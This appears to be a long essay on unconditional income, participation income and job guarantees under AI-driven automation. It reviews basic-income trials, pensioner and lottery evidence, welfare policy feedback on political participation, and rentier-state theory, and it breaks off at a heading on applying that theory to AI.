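Suppose the benefits office paid Ruth $1,800 a month without conditions. She could earn and save without risking the payment, so she would have more choices. She would still have no occupation, and if AI did all the bookkeeping, she could not return to her old one. People disagree about whether the extra choices would make up for that.

Philippe Van Parijs argues in *Real Freedom for All* (1995) that people need the means, as well as the legal right, to do what they might want to do. An unconditional income lets them refuse a bad job, study or look after a parent, and he thinks the state should not rank these choices.

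Others think money can't replace the respect people get from being useful. Rawls held that people who surf all day should find a way to support themselves. He later wanted society to act as employer of last resort, because he thought people without meaningful work lose self-respect. The American philosopher Michael Sandel argues in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020) that workers who lose their place in the economy also lose recognition as producers, and that payments do not restore it.

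These critics object on grounds of fairness and self-respect. The fairness objection is that the surfer lives on other people's labour, and it would lose most of its force if machines did nearly all the work. Automation could strengthen the self-respect objection, because people could no longer recover their self-respect by finding a job. Whether the self-respect objection is right depends partly on what people do with unconditional money and how they feel about their lives, which researchers have tested.

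### Trials in three countries

| | Finland, 2017–18 | Texas and Illinois, 2020–23 | Germany, 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 2,000 unemployed people | 1,000 people on low incomes | 107 people living alone on below-average incomes |
| Monthly payment | €560, replacing a benefit of the same size | $1,000 on top of other income | €1,200 on top of other income |
| Effect on employment | None in the first year, six more days of work in the second | 4.1 percentage points lower | None |
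| Effect on wellbeing | Higher than the comparison group, but with no survey beforehand | Higher in the first year only | Higher throughout, and 18 months after the payments ended |

Finland mainly tested the removal of conditions. *Basic income experiment* (2020), by the Finnish social insurance agency Kela, explains that 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 received the money without a means test. They were no better off than before unless they found work, in which case they kept the payment on top of their wages. Verho, Kanninen and Hämäläinen (2021), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, calculate that this reduced the share of full-time pay lost to taxes and withdrawn benefits by 23 percentage points. Employment barely changed despite the much stronger incentive to work. The small rise in the second year is hard to interpret because the government introduced new rules for unemployed people in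 2018.

Recipients of Finland's basic income were more satisfied with their lives and under less mental strain than the comparison group, according to *Results of the basic income experiment* (Ministry of Social Affairs and Health and Kela, 2020). Kela's *Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* adds that recipients described more autonomy and better chances to take part in society whether or not their employment had changed. But the University of Helsinki's *The basic income experiment in Finland yields surprising results* explains that the researchers surveyed people only at the end, so they could not establish that the payment caused these differences.

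The American trial, run by the research organisation OpenResearch, added much more to people's incomes. From November 2020 two charities paid 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month for comparison. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40%. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) found that recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group and that their partners cut their hours by about as much. For every dollar the charities paid, the household earned about 28 cents less.

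Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. They also found no improvement in the quality of people's jobs and no significant increase in degrees or new businesses. Vivalt told CBS News that she did not consider the extra leisure a bad outcome, since people had chosen how to spend their time. Supporters of unconditional cash can fairly agree, because they want people to choose for themselves, but her answer won't satisfy anyone who thinks self-respect comes from contributing.

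The money changed recipients' plans more than their careers. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024) on agency reports that recipients were 5% more likely to keep a budget and 8% more likely to plan for large expenses. By the end they were also six percentage points more likely to plan further education, though few of these plans had produced results within three years. One recipient said she felt "more in control of my destiny".

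### Where the gains faded

In the American trial, recipients were happier than the comparison group in the first year. By the second year the difference had shrunk and was no longer significant, and by the end recipients scored slightly lower, though that could be chance. If the trial had ended after one year, it would have looked like a success. Psychologists call this pattern adaptation, in which people get used to having more money and judge their lives by a new standard.

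In Germany, recipients' gains in well-being lasted after the payments ended. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025, updated March 2026) compared the 107 recipients with 1,580 similar people who received no payments. An index of mental health, purpose in life and life satisfaction was 0.38 SD higher among recipients during the three years of payments and 0.36 SD higher 18 months after they ended. Recipients also rated their autonomy 0.32 SD higher, saved about a third of the money and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. Only satisfaction with income faded, from a gain of 0.68 SD after six months to 0.35 SD at the end of the payments.

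Purpose in life is the measure most relevant to the self-respect objection, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the other measures. Recipients gained 0.25 SD relative to the comparison group, but about half of that came from a decline in the comparison group. More than two million people had registered after a public announcement that described the €1,200 payments, so those who missed out may have been disappointed. Bohmann and colleagues think disappointment is unlikely to explain their results, because recipients' mental health improved while the comparison group's stayed about the same. Disappointment may still partly explain the result for purpose in life. The American organisers avoided this problem by inviting people to a programme that paid "$50 or more".

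Bohmann and colleagues suggest that the German payments worked better because each recipient lived alone and controlled all the money, whereas American recipients shared theirs with a household of three on average. They also suggest that nearly universal health insurance let Germans spend the money on changing their lives instead of covering emergencies. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results, and no trial has varied either factor.

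Their other explanation is that more of the German participants had jobs, 94% at the start compared with 58% in the American trial. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found that German recipients were no less likely to be employed than the comparison group. They may have moved slightly towards part-time work, and a few more enrolled in training. Bohmann and colleagues think staying in work probably helped recipients' wellbeing, because a job provides a daily routine, company, status and a shared purpose. The best results for autonomy therefore come from a trial in which almost all recipients had both the money and a job.

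### Recipients who valued work more

In the American trial, unconditional cash slightly increased recipients' respect for work, which critics often expect it to reduce. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* on attitudes to work reports that the money raised an index of the value people placed on work by 2%. Recipients also became more likely to support work requirements for Medicaid.

Interviews suggest why. Kenzie, a mother of four in Illinois, had no formal job at the start. She felt guilty about depending on her family and said she was "a little bit of a failure". She used some of the payments to train for an insurance licence, and by the end she had a job. She credited her own effort as well as the payments, and said some other people would have wasted the money.

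Unconditional payments did not stop Kenzie from judging herself and others by their work. Her case is evidence against the hope that cash will quickly weaken the link between work and respect. The health data may be another sign that this link persists. In the September 2025 version of their paper, Vivalt and colleagues report that recipients were 4.3 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to say they had a disability. This may be because recipients saw doctors more often, but the researchers also suggest that some people who had stopped working may have come to see themselves as disabled because disability is a more respectable reason for not having a job.

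### What the trials could not test

Dozens of smaller American trials do not settle the question. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, counts 122 pilots since 2017. In the 30 that assigned people at random and published employment results, cash raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), from the Economic Security Project, which campaigns for such payments, reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60% of the programmes it reviewed. Without a comparison group, such a rise is weak evidence that the payments caused it, because many pilots began during the pandemic, when unemployment was unusually high. In the OpenResearch trial, employment rose from 58% to 72% among recipients, but it also rose from 59% to 74% in the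 comparison group.

All of these payments were temporary. A 30-year-old who gave up a career for three years of $1,000 a month would need another job at 33, so most people had good reason to keep working. Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients did more to look for jobs in the final year, knowing the money was about to stop. People with a permanent income might work much less, or make bolder plans because they could rely on it.

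The trials also paid too few people to change how a community lives. The American recipients were spread across 19 counties, and most of their neighbours still went to work. Free time is worth more when friends have it too. Cristobal Young and Chaeyoon Lim found in *Time as a Network Good* (2014) that unemployed Americans feel better at weekends, much as workers do. If everyone in Ruth's street had a dividend and no job, she would have more company on weekdays and nobody could look down on her for being at home, but fewer people would have a routine she could join.

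Most importantly, jobs still existed, so a recipient who stayed at home had chosen to and could change her mind. A payment increases agency when it gives people more choice between work and leisure, but it can't give that choice to people whom no employer wants.

### Pensioners and lottery winners

Pensioners have an income without a job, but comparing them with workers can make retirement look harmful, because people in poor health often retire early. The economists Aspen Gorry, Devon Gorry and Sita Slavov dealt with this in *Does Retirement Improve Health and Life Satisfaction?* (2018) by using the ages at which Americans qualify for pensions, since qualifying leads both healthy and ill people to retire. They found that retirement raised life satisfaction within a few years and improved health later. However, Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore found in *The Mortality Effects of Retirement*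 (2018) that deaths among American men rise by about 2% just after they turn 62, when they can first claim Social Security and many stop working.

*Changing Identity* (2014), by Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb, provides more direct evidence about standing. It used a long-running German household survey to follow people as they retired. Those who retired from a job were about as satisfied with their lives afterwards as before. Those who had been unemployed for a long time became markedly more satisfied when they retired, although they had no job before or after. The economists conclude that these people felt better because society no longer expected them to work.

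This is the best evidence that people can live without a job and keep their self-respect, and it suggests that much of the pain of unemployment comes from failing to meet the expectation that adults should work. If AI ended that expectation, unemployed people might feel the same relief. But most pensioners have worked for decades, and their neighbours regard the pension as earned. A 25-year-old who had never worked would have no such record, and would face 60 years of free time instead of 20.

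Lottery winners clearly did not earn their prizes, and they can be any age. Bohmann and colleagues cite a study of Swedish winners which found that large prizes did not improve mental health and raised long-term life satisfaction by only 0.034 SD for each $100,000. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 is $5,000 a year. The German recipients got about three times as much each year, so we would expect a gain of about 0.1 SD for them based on the Swedish result. Their actual gain on the same kind of question was 0.35 SD. Regular payments may do more good than a lump sum, as Bohmann and colleagues argue, or the German trial may have overstated the benefit because it was small.

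Most winners also keep their jobs. David Cesarini and colleagues found in 2017 that Swedish winners reduced their yearly earnings by only about 1.1% of the prize, or roughly $11,000 a year for someone who wins $1 million. The evidence from lotteries is therefore mostly about workers who became richer. People also don't assume that a lottery winner who stops work has failed to find a job, so winners avoid the contempt that a displaced bookkeeper might face.

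### Work compared with cash

In the early 1930s the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and two colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed. The villagers had far more free time, but they borrowed only about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging. They lost track of time and gave up activities they had once enjoyed. They were also very poor, so the study can't separate the effects of losing work from the effects of losing income.

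Reshmaan Hussam, Erin Kelley and colleagues separated the effects of work and income in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022). They randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to receive paid work, the same amount of money without work, or neither. Paid work improved people's wellbeing far more than cash alone, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay.

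This strongly supports the view that money alone is not enough. But refugees in the camps had very few other ways to fill their time, and people with a comfortable income, a safe home and a choice of clubs and classes might miss work less. The jobs also lasted only weeks, so the benefit could have faded over time, as the American recipients' happiness did.

### Participation income and its gatekeepers

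The British economist Anthony Atkinson wanted to keep the link between income and contribution without limiting contribution to paid work. In *The Case for a Participation Income* (1996) he proposed a flat payment to everyone who takes part in society through a job, self-employment, job search, approved education or training, caring for children or for elderly or disabled relatives, or approved voluntary work. People too ill or too old to take part would also receive it. In *Inequality: What Can Be Done?* (2015) he suggested that people of working age might contribute about 35 hours a week.

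Atkinson proposed a participation income mainly for a political reason. He thought voters would reject a payment to people who did nothing, but might accept one that required something in return. Recipients would also have a better answer when a neighbour asks what they do all day.

Under a participation income, someone must decide which activities count, as with pension credits for unpaid care. Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton argue in *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income* (2007) that such a scheme can't include nearly everyone, be cheap to run and enforce a real participation requirement at once.

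Automation would make it harder to check who qualifies for an income that requires a contribution. Today officials could approve most adults from payroll records and check only the rest. If few people had wages, nearly everyone would have to qualify through care, study or volunteering, and an office might have to decide whether 20 hours a week in a choir counts.

Requiring people to qualify for an income through approved organisations would also create new kinds of power. Suppose Colin lost his fund payout and qualified instead by volunteering at a food bank. The manager who signed his hours could threaten his income. Anderson counted this sort of command over others among the hierarchies. A government could also refuse to approve organisations that criticised it, so a person might qualify by coaching football but not by campaigning for tenants.

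Ireland avoided some of these problems by defining contribution narrowly. From 2022 it paid 2,000 artists €325 a week for three years. Applicants had to show that they were practising artists, for example through membership of a professional body or income from their art, and the government chose among them by lottery. It did not check how much art the recipients produced. The scheme respected artists' independence, but it worked only because most people are not artists and do not expect to qualify.

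A government could instead ask people to state on a form once a year how they contribute, and then pay them without checking. This would be close to an unconditional income, and officials would have little power over anyone. The form might still matter to some voters, since conservatives in the American stigma experiment found programmes with light requirements more shameful, but people would soon learn that any answer was accepted.

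### A guaranteed job

A job guarantee offers paid work to anyone who wants it, usually through local government or charities. It would give people company and a routine as well as money. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, the small majority who preferred guaranteed jobs to guaranteed income mostly cited identity, purpose and social connection. Only 27% of participants who judged their own jobs called them good, although 67% thought their work made a meaningful contribution. Those who preferred guaranteed jobs may have had in mind much better ones than a guarantee would provide.

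The most careful test took place in Marienthal, the village that Jahoda studied. From 2020 the public employment service offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for about a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the scheme in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* (2022). They randomly assigned some participants to start earlier than others, and found that those in work had more income security, more structure to their days and more social contact, and felt more valued. Their physical health did not change. The evaluation had only about 60 participants, and because they gained both work and money, it can't show how much each contributed.

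The Marienthal jobs were voluntary. This matters for agency because if a person loses her income by refusing a job, her manager has more power over her than the benefits office has over Ruth, since the manager can also tell her what to do all day. Under the Casar bill, the bodies that received the grants would also choose whom to hire.

Transformative AI raises a harder problem, because workers would know that a machine could do their jobs faster. Painting a school by hand while a robot stands idle may feel more like an exercise than a contribution. Jobs such as keeping a lonely person company or coaching children would avoid this problem, because people may want a human to do them. Nobody knows whether there would be enough of these jobs for everyone who wanted one, and some people would be bad at them.

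A government could also pay everyone an unconditional income and offer jobs to those who want them. Officials would still have to decide which work was worth paying for, but anyone they turned down would still have an income. People who took jobs might still look down on those who didn't, especially if the jobs were scarce and well regarded.

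## Whether receiving benefits changes how people take part in politics

People who live on a public payment have a strong reason to vote, complain or organise when politicians threaten to cut it. But their dealings with the office that pays them may have convinced them that speaking up is useless or risky. Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for a programme's effect on the later political behaviour of the people it serves.

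Benefits can affect political participation in two steps. First, a programme gives people resources, such as money or education, and a reason to defend it. Then people learn what to expect from government in general from the way officials treat them. Broadstreet's *The Electoral Effects of Old-Age Assistance and the Social Security Act* calls this second step "adult political learning". The two steps can work against each other. Ruth's $1,800 a month gives her a strong reason to fight a cut, but she may learn from her interview each spring to keep quiet.

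### Caseworkers and disability cheques

In *Lessons of Welfare*, Soss (1999) compared two American programmes that treated people very differently, using long interviews with 50 recipients, half from each. Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), a cash programme that TANF later replaced, assigned each family a caseworker. Social Security Disability Insurance pays former workers who can no longer work, under fixed rules and with little personal contact.

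The mothers on AFDC described caseworkers who asked demeaning questions and seemed free to decide what a family received. Many concluded that complaining would achieve nothing or make things worse, and assumed the rest of government worked the same way. People on disability insurance were more confident that officials would listen. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, welfare recipients take part in politics less than their low incomes alone would predict.

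Fifty interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are, and the two groups differed before they claimed benefits. People on disability insurance had worked long enough to qualify, while many of the mothers were young and had little experience dealing with institutions. Some of the mothers may already have distrusted government.

### Strict and lenient welfare states

*From Policy to Polity* (Bruch, Ferree and Soss, 2009) tested the idea on a much larger group, using a survey of 7,529 parents of three-year-olds in 20 large American cities. Most of the parents had not been married when the child was born. They reported whether they had voted in the 2000 election and whether they belonged to groups such as unions, church groups and community organisations.

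Bruch and colleagues compared three means-tested programmes. TANF recipients answer to a caseworker who can penalise them. Public housing officials apply fixed rules from a distance. Head Start, a preschool programme, invites parents onto councils that help run its local centres. Because states set many of TANF's rules, the researchers also separated strict states from lenient ones by their work requirements, time limits and penalties. The table compares each programme's recipients with similar parents who did not use it.

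| Programme | Odds of voting | Odds of belonging to a civic group |
|---|---|---|
| TANF in strict states | 22% lower | 31% lower |
| TANF in lenient states | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Public housing | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Head Start | No clear difference | 23% higher |

The odds of voting are the number of people who vote divided by the number who don't, so a 22% fall in the odds means a smaller fall in turnout. If 50 in 100 similar parents voted, about 44 in 100 TANF recipients in strict states would. Higher benefits did not significantly reduce the effect of strict rules. If the same were true of an AI payment, a government could not make up for strict rules by paying more.

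People who end up on TANF may already be less politically active, so Bruch and colleagues controlled for income, education, drug use, criminal convictions and unpaid bills, which most political surveys do not record. They also argue that strict rules should deter the least determined applicants and leave a more active group on the programme, whereas they found a less active one. But strict rules could equally drive away parents who have other options and leave those with the most problems. Most of the southern states in the sample also had strict rules, and those states may differ from others in ways that the researchers could not measure.

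These results suggest that a means test need not discourage people from taking part in public life. This fits the evidence from Mincome, where a means test applied by formula caused little embarrassment. The study included no universal programmes, so it does not show that they do better. Frances Fox Piven, a scholar of welfare and protest, warns against treating recipients as "putty shaped by institutions" (Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Receiving Aid, Receiving Respect*), since they also draw on other parts of their lives.

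Some politicians expected strict welfare rules to help poor people indirectly, by persuading voters that recipients deserved support. Soss and Schram, in *Welfare reform as a failed political strategy*, found that public opinion hardly changed after the 1990s reforms. So the strict rules may have weakened recipients' political voice without much improving public opinion of them.

### Why poorer pensioners defend Social Security

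Social Security pensions reach nearly every older American, and pensioners rarely have to deal with an official. In *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, Campbell (2002) studied whether the programme makes pensioners more politically active. Rich people generally take part more in all kinds of politics, from voting to protesting. But poorer pensioners rely most on Social Security, which in 1992 supplied more than 80% of the income of the poorest two fifths and only 18% of the income of the richest fifth.

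Campbell used a 1990 survey that included 235 Social Security recipients aged 65 or over. Few had complained to an official about their payments in the previous five years, and the likelihood fell steeply as income rose. Voting or donating with the programme in mind was most common among people on moderate incomes and less common among the rich. Campbell concludes that people who depended on the programme acted to protect it.

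Almost everyone who reaches retirement age receives a pension, so it is unlikely that unusually active people chose the programme. Age is a bigger problem, because older people have had decades to get into the habit of voting, and those in the survey had over 12 hours of free time a day, compared with five for people aged 35 to 49. But rich pensioners are also old and have free time, so neither fact explains why poorer ones were more likely to complain. The small sample is a better reason for caution, because a few letter-writers could have produced the pattern.

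In the 1996 election campaign, the parties also contacted low-income pensioners about as often as rich ones, whereas among younger people they mostly contacted the better-off. Pensioners did not always have this influence. According to the Wilson Center's *Congress and the Politics of Aging*, Campbell told a meeting there that no large lobby of older people pressed for Social Security in 1935, and that one grew as the value of benefits rose by nearly 300% between 1950 and 1995. A small AI payment might therefore attract far fewer defenders than one that people lived on.

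Full automation would give everyone as much free time as pensioners have, but it would close the workplaces where many people learn to run a meeting or join a union. Campbell found that pensioners practised such skills in churches and clubs instead. Younger people without jobs might not, because the unemployed villagers of Marienthal gave up many of their activities even though they had more time for them.

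### The GI Bill and benefits that people do not notice

The GI Bill of 1944 paid for American veterans of the Second World War to attend college or learn a trade, and 7.8 million of them, or 51%, used it. Mettler (2002), in *Bringing the State Back In to Civic Engagement*, surveyed veterans in 1998 and found that those who had used the benefit were more active citizens than those who had not. Her later summary, *How the G.I. Bill Built the Middle Class and Enhanced Democracy*, reports that they had belonged to 50% more civic associations and had been significantly more active in politics.

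Education usually makes people more active, so much of the gain could come from going to college. Mettler thinks the way the programme treated veterans also mattered. They found it fair and easy to use, and it gave a factory worker's son the same terms as a banker's son. According to Democracy Journal, the users she interviewed were more active than other educated veterans of their generation, which supports her view.

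Veterans chose whether to use the benefit, however, and ambitious or sociable men may have been more likely both to enrol and to join clubs. Nearly two thirds of the veterans had died by 1998, and the rest had to remember events from decades earlier. *No Soldier Left Behind*, in the Claremont Review of Books, objects that Mettler misreads the significance of every recipient having served in the armed forces. Military service cannot explain the gap between users and non-users, because both groups had served. But it may explain why a generous benefit felt like a reward, and an AI dividend would not have that advantage.

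Mettler's *The Submerged State* (2011) examines benefits that people hardly notice. A survey asked about 1,400 Americans whether they had ever used a government social programme, then asked about specific programmes by name. Of those who had used tax-free education savings accounts, 64% had first said they had never used a government programme. So had 60% of those who deducted mortgage interest from their taxable income, 44% of Social Security pensioners and 25% of people on food stamps.

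People who don't know that the government is helping them have little reason to defend the policy, and may vote for politicians who promise to shrink the state. This doesn't explain the figure for Social Security, since pensioners defend their payments fiercely. Many of them probably know who pays them but regard the money as their own savings, not as a "social programme". People can therefore feel that they earned a payment and still actively defend it, provided that they can see it and know who could take it away.

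### What extra money does to voting

Programmes give people more than money, and the evidence that money alone makes them vote is weak. The largest test is the OpenResearch trial of $1,000 a month. The researchers checked official voting records, and *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior* reports no effect on turnout or political engagement. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the usual gap between richer and poorer voters. OpenResearch also reports no significant change in party loyalty, trust in institutions or support for democracy.

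There were small exceptions. Recipients felt warmer towards their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the money, and rated both their own and other racial groups about two points higher on a 100-point scale. OpenResearch suggests that people in a better mood view everyone more favourably.

Charities made the payments, so the trial tested the effect of extra income without any government involvement. Recipients had no official to deal with, no politician to thank and no election that could extend the payments. The trial is good evidence that a modest rise in income does little by itself to change political participation, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how people would defend a national dividend.

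Other studies of income have found small effects. Geys and Sørensen, in *The causal effect of affluence on voter turnout*, found that Norwegians who won a lottery prize shortly before an election were 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to vote. An effect of that size would be hard to detect among the 3,000 people in the American trial, so the results may not conflict. Schafer (2021), in *Making Unequal Democracy Work*, matched tax records to voter rolls in a northern Italian city and found that turnout fell by three percentage points when a household stopped earning any taxable income. Such a loss is closer to what AI might do to a family, though the effect of losing money is hard to separate from the effect of losing a job.

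A basic income paid by the government in Finland had a clearer effect. The experiment mainly removed the conditions on unemployed people's benefits rather than giving them more money. Salomo Hirvonen, Jerome Schafer and Janne Tukiainen report in *Policy Feedback and Voter Turnout* (2024) that the payment raised turnout in municipal elections by about three percentage points, and that the increase lasted into national elections after the experiment had ended. The government chose recipients at random, so prior differences are unlikely to explain the increase. Together with the American result, this suggests that how the state treats people affects voting more than a larger income does. But the experiment was famous, and taking part in it may have drawn some recipients into politics.

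### Casino payments and the next generation

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in North Carolina opened a casino in the 1990s and began paying part of the profit to every adult member of the tribe twice a year, whatever their income or job. These payments resemble an equal dividend from common wealth. Researchers were already following 1,420 local children and their parents, about a quarter of them Cherokee, in a study of mental health.

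Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2018), in *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior*, matched these families to voting records. The payments averaged roughly $3,500 a year and raised household income by 20% to 25%. The payments made no difference to whether parents voted, and the estimates ruled out effects as small as three percentage points. But children from poorer families, whose parents received the money while they were growing up, were 8 to 20 points more likely to vote as adults, depending on their age and the measure of voting. The published version, *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations* (2020), reaches the same conclusion about both generations.

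Akee and colleagues compared three age groups, whose families first received the money when the children were 13, 15 and 17. If the payments increased voting, the younger Cherokee children should later have voted more than the older ones, by a wider margin than among their non-Cherokee neighbours. This comparison accounts for fixed differences between the two communities, but it can't rule out other changes that affected only the younger Cherokee children. Each age group contained only about 120 Cherokee children, so a range of 8 to 20 points is to be expected.

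The researchers think that money in childhood builds the skills and habits that later make people vote, and that the parents' habits were already set. If so, a dividend introduced in 2030 might not change turnout much until the 2040s. The study counted only state and federal elections, but the tribe controls the casino money and holds its own elections. Parents may have become more active in tribal politics, which affects their payments, and the study would have missed it.

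### Cash and turnout in Latin America

Several Latin American governments give poor families cash if their children attend school and have health checks. In the best-known study, the political scientist Ana De La O estimated that Mexico's programme raised turnout by 5 to 15 percentage points, depending on which places she compared. Kosuke Imai, Gary King and Carlos Velasco Rivera later argued that this result came from errors in the data. Because of this dispute, there is little firm evidence of a large effect.

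Akee and colleagues point out that even if turnout did rise in Mexico, the cash might not be the reason, because parents also had to change their behaviour and politicians had many chances to claim credit for the money. However, politicians also claim credit for real national programmes, so the Mexican evidence, if it were reliable, would be more relevant to a government dividend than the charity payments in the American trial.

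*International remittances, cash transfer assistance and voter turnout in Mexico* found that people who receive money from relatives abroad are less likely to vote, whether or not they also receive cash from the state. They may care less about politics at home because their income doesn't depend on it, or they may be preparing to leave. If the first explanation is right, any scheme that makes people's income seem independent of government could also lower turnout.

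### What this implies for each model

The studies point to three features of a payment that a government can choose: whether recipients can see who pays, how officials treat them, and how many others receive the same money.

| Design | Do people know who pays? | Contact with officials | Who has a reason to defend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal dividend | Yes, if it arrives as a separate payment | Little | Almost everyone |
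| Share in a person's own name | Often not, because it looks like private savings | Little once the account is open | Every holder, and large holders most |
| Contributory pension | Yes | Little | People who have paid in |
| Means-tested payment | Yes | A great deal | People on low incomes |

An equal dividend most resembles Social Security because the payment is visible, few officials are involved and a very large number of people receive it. It would be less visible if the government delivered it as a discount on another bill, as Switzerland does with its carbon rebate.

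The main attraction of an ownership stake is that recipients like Colin feel no shame, because they think of the money as their own and not as help from the state. For the same reason, they may not notice when the state reduces it. A legislature could change the tax on their payouts or the rules of the fund without changing any programme they have heard of. Owners do organise when they see a threat or a gain. Campbell recounts that in 1978, Californian homeowners who stood to save a lot of tax were especially likely to back a cut in property taxes. But the richest owners usually have the most to gain or lose, so everyone would defend their stake as pensioners defend Social Security only if the stakes were equal and clearly linked to government.

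Ruth's payment would probably do the least to strengthen recipients' political voice. She sees it and depends on it, but her caseworker can question her about her private life, and the payment's other defenders are mostly people with little money. Rules like those of public housing would be better, and a formula like Mincome's would be better still. A plan such as Bores's pays nobody until jobs disappear, so a later legislature could repeal it before then without anyone visibly losing anything.

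### Whether people defend only their own payment

Campbell says plainly that the pensioners she studied were politically active out of self-interest. Critics of large payments can reasonably worry that a nation of recipients would behave the same way, voting for bigger payments and against anything that competed with them. Alaska's larger dividends in election years are an example of what this can look like.

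Some evidence suggests that benefits can lead people to take part in public life for reasons other than defending those benefits. Veterans who used the GI Bill joined all kinds of associations, and some took part in the civil rights movement, often years after they had finished using the benefit. Head Start parents were more likely to belong to groups unconnected with the programme. However, both programmes were one-off or temporary, so people had less to defend than they would with a lifelong benefit such as Social Security or an AI dividend.

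Self-interest is also less harmful when everyone receives the same payment. A rich pensioner who defends Social Security also protects her poorer neighbour, who needs it more. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans* concludes that the programme makes political activity more equal across class and race among older people than it is in other age groups. If people lost their bargaining power as workers, defending the dividend might be one of the few things they could still do together.

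But the interests of current recipients can conflict with those of other people. If a fund shares out $2.1 billion, as in the earlier example from Alaska, 600,000 people would each receive $3,500. If a tenth more people qualified, each would receive about $3,180, so existing recipients would gain from keeping newcomers out. They would also gain from spending the fund faster than it grows, which would leave less for people not yet born, and from opposing safety rules that reduced AI profits. An entitlement to a fixed amount would create less hostility towards newcomers because it would not shrink when they arrived, though taxpayers would still see the cost.

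More political activity does not guarantee that a programme survives, either. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* warns that bringing more people into politics may weaken a programme's political position, and that the new voters may well support a party that wants to cut it.

A government could encourage people to look beyond their own payment by giving them a part in running the scheme. Head Start does this through its parent councils, and it was the only programme in Bruch and colleagues' comparison whose users were more active than similar parents. Most people in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey wanted a large representative council for a global AI fund, but it would seat only a few hundred people out of billions. To give ordinary recipients a role like that of Head Start parents, a fund would need thousands of local councils that make real decisions, such as how to spend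 part of the money in their own town.

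## Whether governments still answer to citizens they do not tax

Ruth can vote, complain to her representative and join a march, but this helps her only if the people in power have a reason to respond. They have one today partly because a government needs its citizens to do the work, pay most of the taxes and serve in the army. Political scientists have long asked what happens in countries where oil pays for the government and taxes matter less. Some writers on AI now fear that governments could stop needing their citizens' money and labour.

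### How a government can stop needing its citizens

The theory starts with early modern Europe. As wars grew more expensive, rulers could no longer pay for them out of their own lands and began to tax their subjects systematically. Subjects could hide their property or rebel, so rulers often had to offer them better government, or a say in it, to get them to pay. The political scientist Michael Herb objected in 2003 that this bargain worked only because the assemblies of the time helped collect the taxes, which modern parliaments do not do.

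A rentier state relies on resource income instead of taxing its citizens, so its rulers have less need to bargain with them. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, the political scientist Michael Ross (2001) describes several ways this could weaken democracy. A government that sells oil can keep taxes low, and people who pay little may have less reason to ask where the money goes. It can also spend more on favours to dampen discontent and on police to deal with what remains. Because oil production needs few workers, a country can grow rich without the social changes that tend to produce democracy elsewhere.

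An AI dividend could have the same effect as the favours in this account, even if everyone got the same amount. People who receive $1,800 a month from their government may decide that criticising it isn't worth the trouble, and a ruler could raise the payment whenever protests began.

AI revenue would resemble oil money only in some respects. Ross quotes Hazem Beblawi's definition of a rentier state, whose income comes from foreigners, goes directly to the state, and is produced by only a few people. A fully automated AI industry might employ even fewer people than an oil field. But many of its customers would be domestic, and its revenue would reach private companies before the government. Ross explains that farm exports do not create rentier states because farming employs many people and the money goes to private owners.

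By that reasoning, a public fund that owned AI companies would be closer to a state oil company than a tax on their profits would be. This is awkward for supporters of public ownership, though less so if the fund is small relative to tax revenue. The Sanders fund could pay out at most about $350 billion a year at current valuations, while the federal government collects roughly $5 trillion, most of it from individuals' incomes and wages. The United States would come much closer to being a rentier state if those wages disappeared, whoever owned the AI companies.

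### What oil did to governments

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries more dependent on oil and mineral exports were less democratic. Many researchers have since repeated the analysis with better data. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2013) reports that a statistical summary of 29 studies also found that oil harms democracy, and that no country with a high income from oil and gas has successfully become democratic since 1960.

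Comparing countries can mislead, however. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in far more than its oil, and might have been undemocratic without it. Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed countries over long periods to see whether each became less democratic as it grew more dependent on its resources. They found no sign that greater dependence undermined democracy or made moves towards it less complete.

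Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined this analysis, which uses data from as early as 1800. Ross's review concludes that oil began to prolong authoritarian rule only after the 1970s, and that the effect holds up in recent studies that compare countries with their own past. The timing makes sense, because many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies then and began to keep most of the profit. An effect that recent would be hard to see in an average over two centuries.

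Even if Ross is right, his findings are less alarming for countries that are already democratic. Oil's best-supported effect is helping autocracies survive, and there is much less evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies. Norway has remained a democracy, although its fuel exports were worth 13% of GDP in 1995. Researchers also disagree about why oil has this effect. If the main reason is that oil money pays for more police, taxing citizens again would do little to help.

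### The argument applied to AI

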